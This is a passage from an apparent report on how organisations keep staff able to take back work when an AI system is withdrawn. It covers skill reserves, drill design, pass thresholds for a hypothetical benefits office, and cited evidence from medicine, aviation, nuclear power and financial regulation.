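starting stock ≥ K / q^(L − 1)

The required reserve rises steeply when skill fades faster or training takes longer, as the formula gives for a requirement of 1:

| Skill that survives each period | New training helps after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 7 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
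| 90% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 3.81 |

Departures count as lost skill. If the remaining staff keep 95% of their skill and 5% of the skilled people leave each period, about 90% of the total skill remains after each period. Training the organisation has already arranged reduces the reserve it needs. If trainees who will add 0.2 to the stock are due one period after the interruption begins, a starting stock of 1.15 is enough in the example. Trainees due in the fourth period after the interruption begins arrive too late to reduce the requirement.

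The calculation can also be used to estimate how often staff need to practise. Suppose a drill leaves them with a skill level of 2, and they lose 10% of their skill each period while the AI works. Their skill falls to 1.46 after three periods and 1.31 after four, and 1.31 is below the 1.372 they need when an interruption starts. If a period is three months, a yearly drill is slightly too rare. The length of a period and the rate of loss are hypothetical in Gan and Gan's example, so an organisation would have to measure its own.

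The formula assumes that working without the AI doesn't restore skill before the new training takes effect. This assumption is a poor fit for the benefits office, where staff go from 12 claims a day to 21 through practice alone. It fits rare tasks better. Caseworkers who see a forged payslip once a month, and seldom learn about the ones they missed, may improve little at finding them during a withdrawal.

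### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

An organisation may let its reserve shrink because its AI is good. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Each period, the organisation chooses how much routine work to keep for people as practice and how much training to buy. It tries to minimise the cost of both plus the expected harm from missed errors. The organisation bears all of that harm itself (one that bore only part would keep less skill). Gan and Gan let three checkers of different quality run for a long time and then take each one away.

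| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | At the onset of an interruption | One period later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

Replacing the worst checker with the best raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0% to 21.5% when an interruption begins. People with no training for the task would detect 12.6%. Detection at the start of an interruption falls because extra human skill prevents few additional errors when a checker finds nearly everything, so the organisation pays for less of it. The organisation gives up practice first, then training, because the first units of training are cheaper.

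Over a long history that includes interruptions, the organisation misses fewer errors with the best checker (8.8%) than with the worst (15.0%), so it has chosen well by its own standard. During interruptions alone, however, it misses more with the best checker (41.3%) than with the worst (23.0%), a weakness that a manager who looked only at the long-run average would not see.

All these percentages come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The most important assumption is that people and the checker can substitute for each other, so a better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is working. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and the result may not hold for them. The model also assumes that staff lose 15% of their skill per period (more than the 10% in the reserve example), that errors are equally common whether or not the checker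 works, and that 5% of sound cases raise a false alarm.

The 21.5% applies after a long spell without interruptions, which is the worst case. Averaged over all the simulated interruptions, detection with the best checker starts at 28.2%. In the simulation, new training takes effect in the next period, so people recover quickly. If training took four periods to take effect, as in the reserve example, detection would stay low for longer.

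The pattern of interruptions matters as well as their total length. In the simulation, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, mostly in long spells. An interruption has a 3% chance of starting after a working period and an 88% chance of continuing after an interrupted one. With the intermediate checker, the first unit of skill is worth 1.98 in the model's cost units while the checker works and 4.38 during an interruption. If the checker were unavailable at random 20% of the time, that unit would always be worth 2.46. An organisation whose interruptions are rare but long therefore has less reason to build skill before an interruption and more reason to rebuild it once one starts, when training may come too late for the first decisions.

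### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known field evidence on skill after routine use of AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can assist by marking possible growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

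The study compares two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study did not report withdrawal times (how long doctors spend looking as they pull the camera out), so the doctors may have been as skilled as before but quicker. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. This counts against a real loss of skill, although a study of this size could miss a decline in detecting advanced growths, which are rare.

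A Norwegian trial detected no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and again without it. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the one used in the Polish study.

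| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything between a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%, so a moderate loss remains possible. The AI had not helped them, and they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, so the inexperienced ones may have improved through practice, which could hide a loss.

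The two studies do not settle whether AI weakens doctors' unaided detection. They also involve a milder reliance on AI than the benefits office's, because the doctors still carried out every examination themselves, while the office's staff have watched an AI decide every claim.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, but the published ones are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in the United States. One group worked on problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign that a participant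 had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided (AI group / comparison group) | Skipped (AI group / comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The people who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. They also skipped more, but the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Of the two experiments on fractions, the second is more reliable. In the first, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers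 shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

How people had used the AI seemed to affect how well they did later. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who hadn't used it. People chose their own approach, so the differences may partly reflect who was in each group, although all the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

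Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who rely on them don't find out what they can do alone. Early in a withdrawal, either effect could make caseworkers give up on difficult claims. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test came immediately afterwards, and participants lost no money by skipping. The experiments therefore can't show whether the effect disappears within an hour or accumulates over two years.

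*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which analysed 124 people who solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who had had cheap access to help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. If the benefits office's staff slowed down by the same proportion, they would decide about 870 claims a day instead of 1,050, and the backlog would grow even if an audit of their decisions found nothing wrong.

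Other research gives reasons not to assume a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions while they had it, and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards. Margondai and colleagues point to two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills, but they consider it an open question whether AI that does the reasoning itself will have a different effect.

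Trattner also separates the immediate effect of removing a tool from the lasting effect of having used it. A drill measures the immediate effect directly, since staff who decide 12 claims on day 1 may be slow only because the work is slow without an AI. To estimate the lasting effect, the benefits office could randomly choose a few caseworkers to decide claims by hand all year. If those caseworkers decide 20 claims on the first day of the drill and their colleagues decide 12, lost practice probably explains much of the gap.

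### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear power already require people to practise skills they may need when automation fails. Under US rules cited by Gan and Gan, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days to serve. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and, as part of requalification, practises specified emergencies each year.

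The benefits office could copy all three parts of the reactor rules by requiring each caseworker to decide a minimum number of claims unaided every quarter, take an annual test, and work under supervision if they fall behind. It would also have to record the practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did.

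Hours of practice are only a proxy for skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a precise manual approach better than total experience did. In another study they cite, pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Similarly, a caseworker might remember how to use the case system but no longer know which questions to ask a claimant.

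### From a few hours to eighteen days

Technical outages at AI providers usually end within hours. If the benefits office loses its AI for half a working day, its best option may be to let about 500 claims wait until the AI is back.

In June 2026 users lost access to two of Anthropic's models for much longer. The company released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because of a reported way round Fable 5's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

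The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back slightly earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June. Deutsche Welle reported that the restrictions lasted about three weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

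The suspension is evidence of how suddenly and for how long an organisation can lose a model. It doesn't show how well people work without AI, because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available and users could switch to one. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, too short for anyone to lose much skill by relying on it.

The benefits office, with only one AI, would have been in a much worse position. The suspension covered 12 weekdays after the day of the order. If staff had performed as they did in the drill, 1,650 claims would still have been waiting when it ended. They would also have started on a Monday morning with no notice and without knowing when the AI would return, whereas the Pentagon had months to remove Claude. An organisation with months of notice can retrain its staff before it loses the AI, but one with only a weekend has to rely on its capability reserve.

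### How long a drill must run

Gan and Gan suggest that an exercise should test whether people can meet the requirement until help arrives, whether that help is a restored system, newly trained staff or qualified people from outside. If new caseworkers need 12 weeks of training, the benefits office needs evidence covering 60 working days. Its ten-day drill covers a sixth of that, but few organisations could justify switching off an AI for that long.

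The office could run a longer drill with a small team. If it gives five staff, chosen by lot, 100 claims a day for 12 weeks, it uses 300 working days of staff time, compared with 500 for the full drill. It can then see whether the team's output falls or its errors rise in the second month, and which of its other duties suffer. But the team can ask 45 colleagues for advice and has the foreign-income experts almost to itself, which wouldn't be the case if the whole office took part. So the office still needs a shorter drill with everyone involved.

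During the full drill, the organiser can simulate an illness by sending one of the three experts home on day 3 without warning and asking the other staff not to phone them. Managers should also let people take their normal holidays.

A single drill, however long, can't show how much skill staff will have at the next withdrawal. The office has to repeat the drill and compare the first days of each, because practice later hides the loss of skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisations with the best and worst checkers are 53 percentage points apart when an interruption begins but only about six apart after ten periods. If staff decide 12 claims each on the first day of this year's drill and ten similar claims each on the first day of next year's, their reserve of skill has probably shrunk. A refresher course the week before the drill would hide this decline, which matters unless the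 office can count on a week's notice of a real withdrawal.

Tests with planted errors can also track the reserve, but small tests miss gradual losses. Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′, an index of how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of that square is about 0.8 for staff with the intermediate checker, while a period without practice lowers it by only 0.37. Three periods without practice would lower it by about 0.95, which is still hard to distinguish from chance with two tests of this size. The office would need to use more cases, combine results from many staff or compare tests further apart, and its staff might lose too much skill before it detects the decline.

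## What thresholds should count as a pass

On day 9 of the drill, staff at the benefits office began keeping up with the 1,000 daily claims. At the end of day 10, 1,750 claims were waiting, and staff had got about 3.5% of decisions wrong. To judge whether staff have taken the function back, the office should set thresholds based on the harm claimants suffer as the service gets worse, because staff would always pass thresholds based on what they can manage.

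### Working back from harm to limits

The PRA suggests one way to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that a firm can tolerate. The firm imagines that the service is unavailable for a certain time and judges the damage. It then imagines longer stoppages until further disruption would endanger the firm, its policyholders or the financial system. The firm should ignore the stoppage's cause, likelihood and frequency, because the tolerance limits the damage from a single disruption.

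The FCA's limit is the point at which harm becomes intolerable. Browne Jacobson, a law firm, quotes the regulator as saying that such harm is much more severe than inconvenience and that consumers can't easily recover from it. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* lists factors for firms to consider, including how vulnerable their clients are, how many clients could be harmed, how much money they could lose, and what would happen if several services failed together because they share resources.

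Suppose the benefits office studies what happened to claimants during past delays. People who waited a day or two were annoyed, and some borrowed from relatives and paid them back. Among those who waited more than three working days, some missed a rent payment and a few lost their homes, which a late benefit payment can't undo. The office therefore sets a limit of three working days. Claimants with no money for food come to serious harm sooner, so urgent claims need a same-day limit.

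The office also needs to limit how long staff take to clear the backlog, because both regulators want tolerances to hold at peak times. Suppose a rise in rents can bring a busy fortnight with 1,300 new claims a day, and the office usually gets 20 working days' notice. If staff decide 1,050 claims a day and start the fortnight with no backlog, they end it with 2,500 claims waiting and a longest wait of about 2.4 days. If they start the notice period with a backlog of 1,750 and reduce it by 50 a day, 750 old claims remain when the fortnight begins. By the end, 3,250 claims are waiting and the longest wait is about 3.1 days, which is over the limit. The office therefore requires staff to be able to clear the backlog within 20 working days.

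An office can base its error limit on its capacity to correct errors. Suppose half of all wrong decisions lead to appeals, and the office can hear 25 appeals a day. If staff get more than 50 of their 1,000 daily decisions wrong, appeals arrive faster than the office can hear them, and people who were wrongly refused wait longer and longer for their money. The resulting limit of 5% does little for people who never appeal, which is another reason to set a separate limit on grave errors.

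Once a firm has set its tolerance, the PRA expects it to derive requirements for people and technology, such as capacity, recovery time objectives (RTOs) and recovery point objectives (RPOs). In the drill, staff had access to the case system from the start, and the longest wait was 1.8 days. If their permissions had taken one working day to arrive, the longest wait would have been about 2.8 days, and if they had taken two, about 3.8. The RTO for permissions is therefore one working day. An office that sets an RTO of two days because its technicians can manage that will break its limit on waiting without noticing.

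The limit on clearing time determines how many staff the office needs. With 51 people at work, clearing the backlog after day 10 would take 23 working days, and with 52 it would take 16. If one person in ten is ill or on leave on an average day, the office has to employ 58 people to have 52 at work.

Both regulators accept that a firm may sometimes need to exceed its tolerance. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm should generally do so if staying within the tolerance would increase the risk of harm to clients. If the benefits office finds that its case records are corrupt, it should stop deciding claims, even if people then wait for more than three days. It should also report that it exceeded its tolerance.

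### Limits on correctness, and fallbacks without staff

Shelby proposes extending impact tolerances to correctness, which requires a firm to decide in advance how wrong a model's output can be before it treats the model as failed. The firm would watch for changes in the data the model receives, test the model on cases with known answers, and switch to its fallback when correctness drops below the threshold. It should detect the failure before its customers or regulator do. The PRA's tolerances also cover integrity, but the only figure the PRA requires every firm to set is for time.

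Shelby doesn't suggest any figures either. In the benefits office, the 5% limit would apply to the AI as well as to the staff. If a fault raised the AI's error rate to 6%, the service would be outside its tolerance even if the AI still decided every claim on the day it arrived. Below 5%, the office may have reasons to act or to wait. At an AI error rate of 4%, for example, switching to staff who get 3.5% wrong would avoid five wrong decisions per 1,000 claims but create a backlog lasting weeks. Above 5%, the office has to act. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring the AI is much harder when an outside supplier owns the model and may change it without notice.

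Shelby's framework uses four tiers to set how much preparation an AI system needs. The tier depends on how critical the system is and on what the firm could do without it (whether the dependency is substitutable, degradable or irreducible).

| Tier | Dependency | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly critical and irreducible | Assurance from the provider, plans for leaving it, attention from the board, and redesign to make the AI replaceable |
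| 2 | Highly critical, but degradable or substitutable | A tolerance for working with the AI degraded or removed, and regular rehearsals |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Containment, and a watch for any growth in importance |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

A dependency is degradable only if the firm can revert within its tolerance. The benefits office would probably put its AI in Tier 2, since staff can decide claims by hand, but they need 35 working days to clear a backlog and the office's own limit is 20. The AI therefore isn't yet degradable, and it belongs in Tier 1 unless another AI could replace it. Two more people at work would move it to Tier 2. The classification is therefore only as reliable as its thresholds, and Shelby describes it as a qualitative tool that still needs finer measurement.

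Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". In one of the paper's examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first questions, but a staffed contact centre could still handle the full volume. Shelby thinks the main danger is that the firm will be tempted to shrink the centre until it can no longer handle that volume, while still listing it as the fallback. The benefits office would reach that point if the number of people at work fell from 52 to 47, the level at which its backlog never clears.

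A pass should depend only on the people, permissions and tools that the office already has at its normal level of staffing. A written plan can help managers choose which claims to decide first, and it may shorten the training of new recruits, but without staff the office can't decide a claim on day 1.

### A floor or the lowest expected cost

An impact tolerance sets a minimum level of performance that must hold during every withdrawal, however rare withdrawals are. An organisation could instead choose the level of preparation that minimises the combined total of the cost of keeping people ready and the harm from errors, weighting each possible interruption by its probability. It would then spend less on preparing for rarer interruptions.

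Gan and Gan compare the two approaches in their simulation of organisations with automated checkers. The floor requires an organisation to always have enough human skill to detect at least 50% of errors if the checker fails. The costs below are in the model's own units, and every organisation starts with the same stock of skill.

| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of the 50% floor |
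|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 (about 15%) |

The floor adds no cost for the organisations with the two weaker checkers, because their cheapest plans already keep enough skill, though only just enough with the intermediate checker. With the strongest checker, the cheapest plan lets skill fall well below the floor, so the organisation has to spend more to meet it. Its total cost is then still only 0.807, compared with 1.203 for the organisation with the intermediate checker. In this model, an organisation could therefore adopt the strongest checker, pay for the floor and still save money. Like the simulation's other figures, the 15% is only illustrative.

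The argument for minimising expected cost is that money spent on readiness can't be spent on anything else. Suppose a reserve of trained staff costs the benefits office £500,000 a year and would prevent £10 million of harm in a withdrawal. If the chance of a withdrawal is 2% a year, the reserve prevents an average of £200,000 of harm a year. The office would help claimants more by spending the £500,000 on something else, but a floor would require it to pay for the reserve.

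If the chance is 10%, however, the same reserve prevents an average of £1 million of harm a year and is well worth its cost. The reserve is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%, and an office that has never lost its AI can hardly tell whether the chance is 2% or 10%. Gan and Gan therefore see an advantage in the floor, which an organisation can set without estimating how often interruptions happen or how long they last. They add that errors may become more common during an interruption, for example because one faulty update disables the checker and introduces mistakes. An organisation that assumed a constant rate of errors would then have kept too little skill, whereas the floor would still guarantee that the same share of errors is detected.

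A floor also protects the people who would suffer most. In an expected-cost calculation, small savings in every other year can outweigh severe harm to a few claimants in a rare withdrawal. For a public service that people can't get elsewhere, this is a strong reason to base a pass on a floor and use expected cost only to decide how far above it to go.

An organisation can meet a floor on detection without becoming better prepared if its staff are free to raise more false alarms. With the strongest checker in Gan and Gan's model, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%. The organisation then meets the 50% floor with no additional skill, but its staff delay four times as many sound cases. A floor on detection therefore needs a limit on false alarms. The level of that limit matters, because people need about twice as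 much skill to detect 90% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5% as they do at 20%.

### The form of existing thresholds

Financial market infrastructures, the British electricity grid and American nuclear plants already have thresholds for recovery. These thresholds don't concern AI and they differ in form, but the benefits office can borrow something from each.

Financial market infrastructures are the systems that clear, settle and record payments and trades. Under international standards published in 2012, their continuity plans should bring critical computer systems back within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. The systems and the service therefore have separate time limits, much as the benefits office has one working day for permissions and three for claims. The standards also allow some discretion. Guidance on cyberattacks,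 summarised by the National Law Review, keeps the two-hour target but tells operators to weigh it against the risk that resuming will spread the attack.

A written target is weak evidence that an organisation can meet it. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021), a review by two international standard-setting bodies, surveyed 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions. Almost all reported having plans designed to meet the standard, but the reviewers had doubts and classed timely recovery as a "serious issue of concern". A few infrastructures did not explicitly aim to recover within two hours. A small number had no other way to process urgent transactions, and some of the rest relied entirely on manual, paper-based methods. A few had no specific plan for a widespread absence of staff.

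The reviewers worked from anonymous and sometimes sketchy survey answers, so they could question the plans but not prove that any would fail. After the survey, Covid-19 sent most staff home, and the infrastructures generally kept running. Some may have been better prepared than their answers suggested. The pandemic was also an easier test in one respect, because their computers still worked.

After a total or partial blackout, Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of Britain's demand within five days, according to its *Electricity System Restoration Standard*. NESO has until 31 December 2026 to put everything in place. A separate NESO document specifies that the percentages refer to peak demand and that there are seven regions. Because the 24-hour threshold applies to each region, restoring more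 than 60% in one can't make up for a shortfall in another.

Staged targets suit people relearning a job, since they rarely go from nothing to full output at once. If the benefits office copied the grid's figures, its staff would meet the first-day target, with exactly 60% of normal output, but miss the five-day target, with 80%. The office could also apply the 60% to each type of claim, as the standard does to each region, so that a quick team for simple claims couldn't hide a shortage of experts on foreign income. But the grid's targets don't include a backlog, because the operator doesn't have to deliver the electricity that people missed, whereas the benefits office still has to decide every claim that arrived while output was low.

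The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007) compares the time available for a task with the time required, instead of setting one fixed time. It deals with staff who work valves and other equipment by hand, outside the control room, to shut a reactor down safely after a fire. The time available runs from the first sign that they need to act until the point when harm would occur if they hadn't. The time required covers working out what is wrong, deciding what to do, fetching tools, walking to the place, doing the job and checking that it worked.

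The time available must exceed the time required by enough to cover what a rehearsal leaves out. A real fire may spread faster than expected. Staff may meet smoke, noise, a locked door or a stiff valve, and some crews are slower than others. If staff have several hours for a simple job, the plant can justify the action briefly. If they have tens of minutes for a complicated one, the NRC accepts that this kind of analysis may not be able to show that they will manage it.

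The document guides NRC staff who assess requests for exemptions from the fire rules. The NRC began to turn its criteria into a regulation but stopped because the change would not have reduced exemption requests by much. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* includes related guidance on when a plant may count manual actions among its layers of defence. According to a later NRC notice, commenters on a draft asked for more help with uncertainty in both times. Setting the margin is evidently difficult even in an industry that practises for emergencies.

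The benefits office has three working days available and needed 1.8, which leaves a margin of 1.2 days. A one-day delay in getting permissions would cut that margin to about 0.2 days. If five of the 50 staff were absent throughout, the longest wait would be 2.7 days at the end of the drill and would pass three days about a week later, because 45 people can't keep up with arrivals. The office should report the margin together with the conditions that the drill made easy.

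### A pass rule for the benefits office

The office can now write a rule that counts the function as reclaimed only if the drill meets three conditions. No claim may wait more than three working days. Staff must be able to clear the backlog without the AI within 20 working days of the end of the drill. Reviewers must show that fewer than 5% of decisions are wrong. No regulator has adopted this rule, and another organisation would need different figures.

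Suppose that reviewers have checked 400 claims so far and found 14 wrong.

| Condition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No claim waits for more than three working days | Longest wait 1.8 days | Met |
| The backlog clears within 20 working days without the AI | 35 working days | Failed |
| The error rate is shown to be below 5% | 3.5% in the sample, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4% | Not shown |

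The office has not taken the function back, and deciding urgent claims first would not have changed any of the three verdicts.

"Failed" and "not shown" call for different remedies. The office failed on the backlog, and to clear it in time it needs at least two more people at work or a faster way of deciding claims. The error rate was "not shown" to be within the limit, so the office needs more evidence, and another 400 checks with a similar result would be enough. If the office recorded "not shown" as a failure, it might retrain staff who are already accurate enough. Recording it as a pass would give the office a reason to check as few claims as possible, since a very small sample can hardly ever show that the error rate is over the limit.

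### Why an average would hide the failure

Combining the results into a single average score, which a manager may prefer, can hide a failure. Suppose the office divides each limit by the result, so that 1 means exactly good enough and higher is better. Waiting scores 3/1.8, or 1.67, clearing time scores 20/35, or 0.57, and the error rate in the sample scores 5/3.5, or 1.43. The average is 1.22, so the office appears to have beaten its target by 22%, even though it failed the clearing-time condition and has not yet shown that it meets another.

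A team can also pass with worse results. For example, a team of 47 never clears its backlog. If it gets only 2.5% of decisions wrong, it scores zero for clearing time, 2 for errors and about 1.32 for waiting, since its longest wait during the drill is about 2.3 days. Its average is 1.11. Different weights would change the score, but any weighted average lets a good enough result on one measure make up for a bad one on another.

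If staff wrongly refuse a family's claim, that family gains nothing from other people getting their decisions a day early. The office can still use an average to compare one year's drill with the next, but staff should pass only if they meet every separate limit.

### Why the office must fix its limits before the drill

After the drill, the manager can find a reasonable argument for changing almost any limit. The manager might say that forty working days is only eight weeks, that the rule should assume overtime because an extra hour each day would have cut the clearing time to about ten days, or that Day 1 was unusual and shouldn't count. The manager may sincerely believe each argument, but is unlikely to look for arguments that would turn a pass into a failure.

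Choosing the pass rule after the test can greatly increase an inadequate team's chance of passing. Suppose the team has a 20% chance of meeting any one version of the rule, and the manager can choose among five versions afterwards. If the versions were independent, the team would meet at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Real versions overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still above the 20% the office intended.

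Besides the three numbers, the office should therefore write down how many claims reviewers will check, whether overtime and borrowed staff count, how it will treat claims marked as "waiting for documents", and which past decisions staff must re-examine. Leaving out 3,000 inherited decisions afterwards, for example, would cut the clearing time from 95 working days to 35. The office should also state that a drill counts as a failure if the organiser stops it early to protect claimants, because an office could otherwise avoid failing by stopping the drill.

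The FCA requires firms to record why they set each impact tolerance at its level, and to keep every version of the record for at least six years. A benefits office could do the same. If a drill shows that a limit was wrong, for example because claimants who waited four days came to no serious harm, the office can change the limit for the next drill and give its reasons. It should still report the current drill against the old limit.

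An organisation held to a fixed limit may choose an easy drill so that it passes. The PRA counters this by telling firms to test a range of scenarios, including some in which they expect to exceed their tolerance, because managers need to know where the service fails. If the benefits office calculates that it will fail with 45 people at work, it could still run that drill to see how quickly waiting times rise. The FCA also requires firms to test again after making improvements in response to an earlier test, so hiring two more caseworkers would not by itself turn the failure into a pass.

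### How little one pass proves

Even with fixed limits and a hard drill, a single pass is weak evidence that staff would succeed again. A team that succeeds 70% of the time would fail in nearly one real withdrawal out of three, but it would usually pass a single drill and would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of passing three independent drills in a row.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Lowest success rate that is still plausible |
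|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 9 | 72% |

A team with a success rate below the figure in the table would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. At one drill a year, the office would need nine straight years of success to rule out a success rate of 70%, and both the staff and the AI would have changed by then.

The NRC guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people have shown that they can do it in the time available, even if they succeeded only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it under somewhat varying conditions with a high rate of success. By that standard, one passed drill would show that taking the function back is feasible.

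The benefits office can get more evidence without waiting nine years. It could split its 50 staff at random into two crews and give each half of the claims, which would produce two results in one fortnight. It could run a separate monthly test of whether permissions arrive within a working day. It should also look at how much each crew passes by, because a crew whose longest wait is one day is more likely to stay under three days next time than a crew whose longest wait is 2.9 days. These results still wouldn't be fully independent, because two crews in the same fortnight face the same mix of claims, and a drill held soon after another tests people who have just had two weeks of practice.

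## Who should set the thresholds

The benefits office failed its drill because staff would need 35 working days to clear the backlog, and the office had set its own limit at 20. Before the next drill, the manager could hire two more caseworkers, which costs money every year, or raise the limit to 40 days at no cost to the office. Claimants would wait longer under the higher limit, so it matters who has the power to change it.

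### What each candidate knows and wants

At least six groups could set the limits. Their interests in the table are a judgement about what is likely, not a research finding.

| Who sets the limits | What they know best | Reason to want lax limits | Reason to want strict limits | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and board | Staff, cases and costs | They pass without hiring anyone | A failure justifies keeping the AI or asking for more money | Owners or ministers, regulators, courts |
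| AI supplier | The model's faults and coming changes | Customers who never practise can't leave | Only the AI can meet the standard | Customers, through the contract |
| Sector regulator | How similar organisations compare | Fewer complaints from the industry | Less blame after a failure | Legislature and courts |
| Legislature | How much harm the public will accept | Lower public spending | Credit for protecting people | Voters |
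| Standards body | Methods of measurement | More organisations adopt the standard | A reputation for rigour | Mainly its own members |
| People who depend on the service | What delays and errors do to them | Lower taxes or fees | Faster and more accurate decisions | Nobody, unless they act through a formal body |

Managers know the work best, but the limits they set may be too lax or too strict. If a failed drill means hiring staff, they have a reason to choose easy limits. If a failed drill counts as a reason to keep the AI, a manager who likes the AI can set the error limit at 2%. Staff with a 3.5% error rate will then fail every drill, and the manager can report that the office can't do without the system. A reviewer should ask for the reasons behind a limit, whether it is strict or lax.

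A board can overrule its managers but relies on them, and sometimes on the supplier, for information. In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how some of the largest ones used AI. In its subsequent letter to the industry, APRA (2026) reports that many boards were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge managers on AI risks. It also reports that they relied too much on suppliers' presentations and didn't look closely enough at how a model might go wrong or how that would affect critical operations.

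The supplier should provide facts but have no vote on the thresholds. It knows things the office needs, such as when the model last changed, but it has no special knowledge of what happens to a claimant who waits four days. It also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the system that the drill removes. The office may not get even the facts, since APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notification.

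Unlike a single office, which sees only its own drills, a regulator can compare many organisations. But a public benefits office may have no regulator like those in finance. If the ministry that runs the office also sets its thresholds, it has the same reason as the managers to avoid hiring, so an audit office or ombudsman would have to compare the organisations instead.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much harm the public should accept, but they act slowly. According to Shelby, the FCA has declined to write AI-specific rules partly because AI changes within months and detailed rules would not keep up. That is a good argument against a law on how to build or test a model, but a weaker one against a limit on how long claimants wait, because their rent is due on the same date whichever model the office uses.

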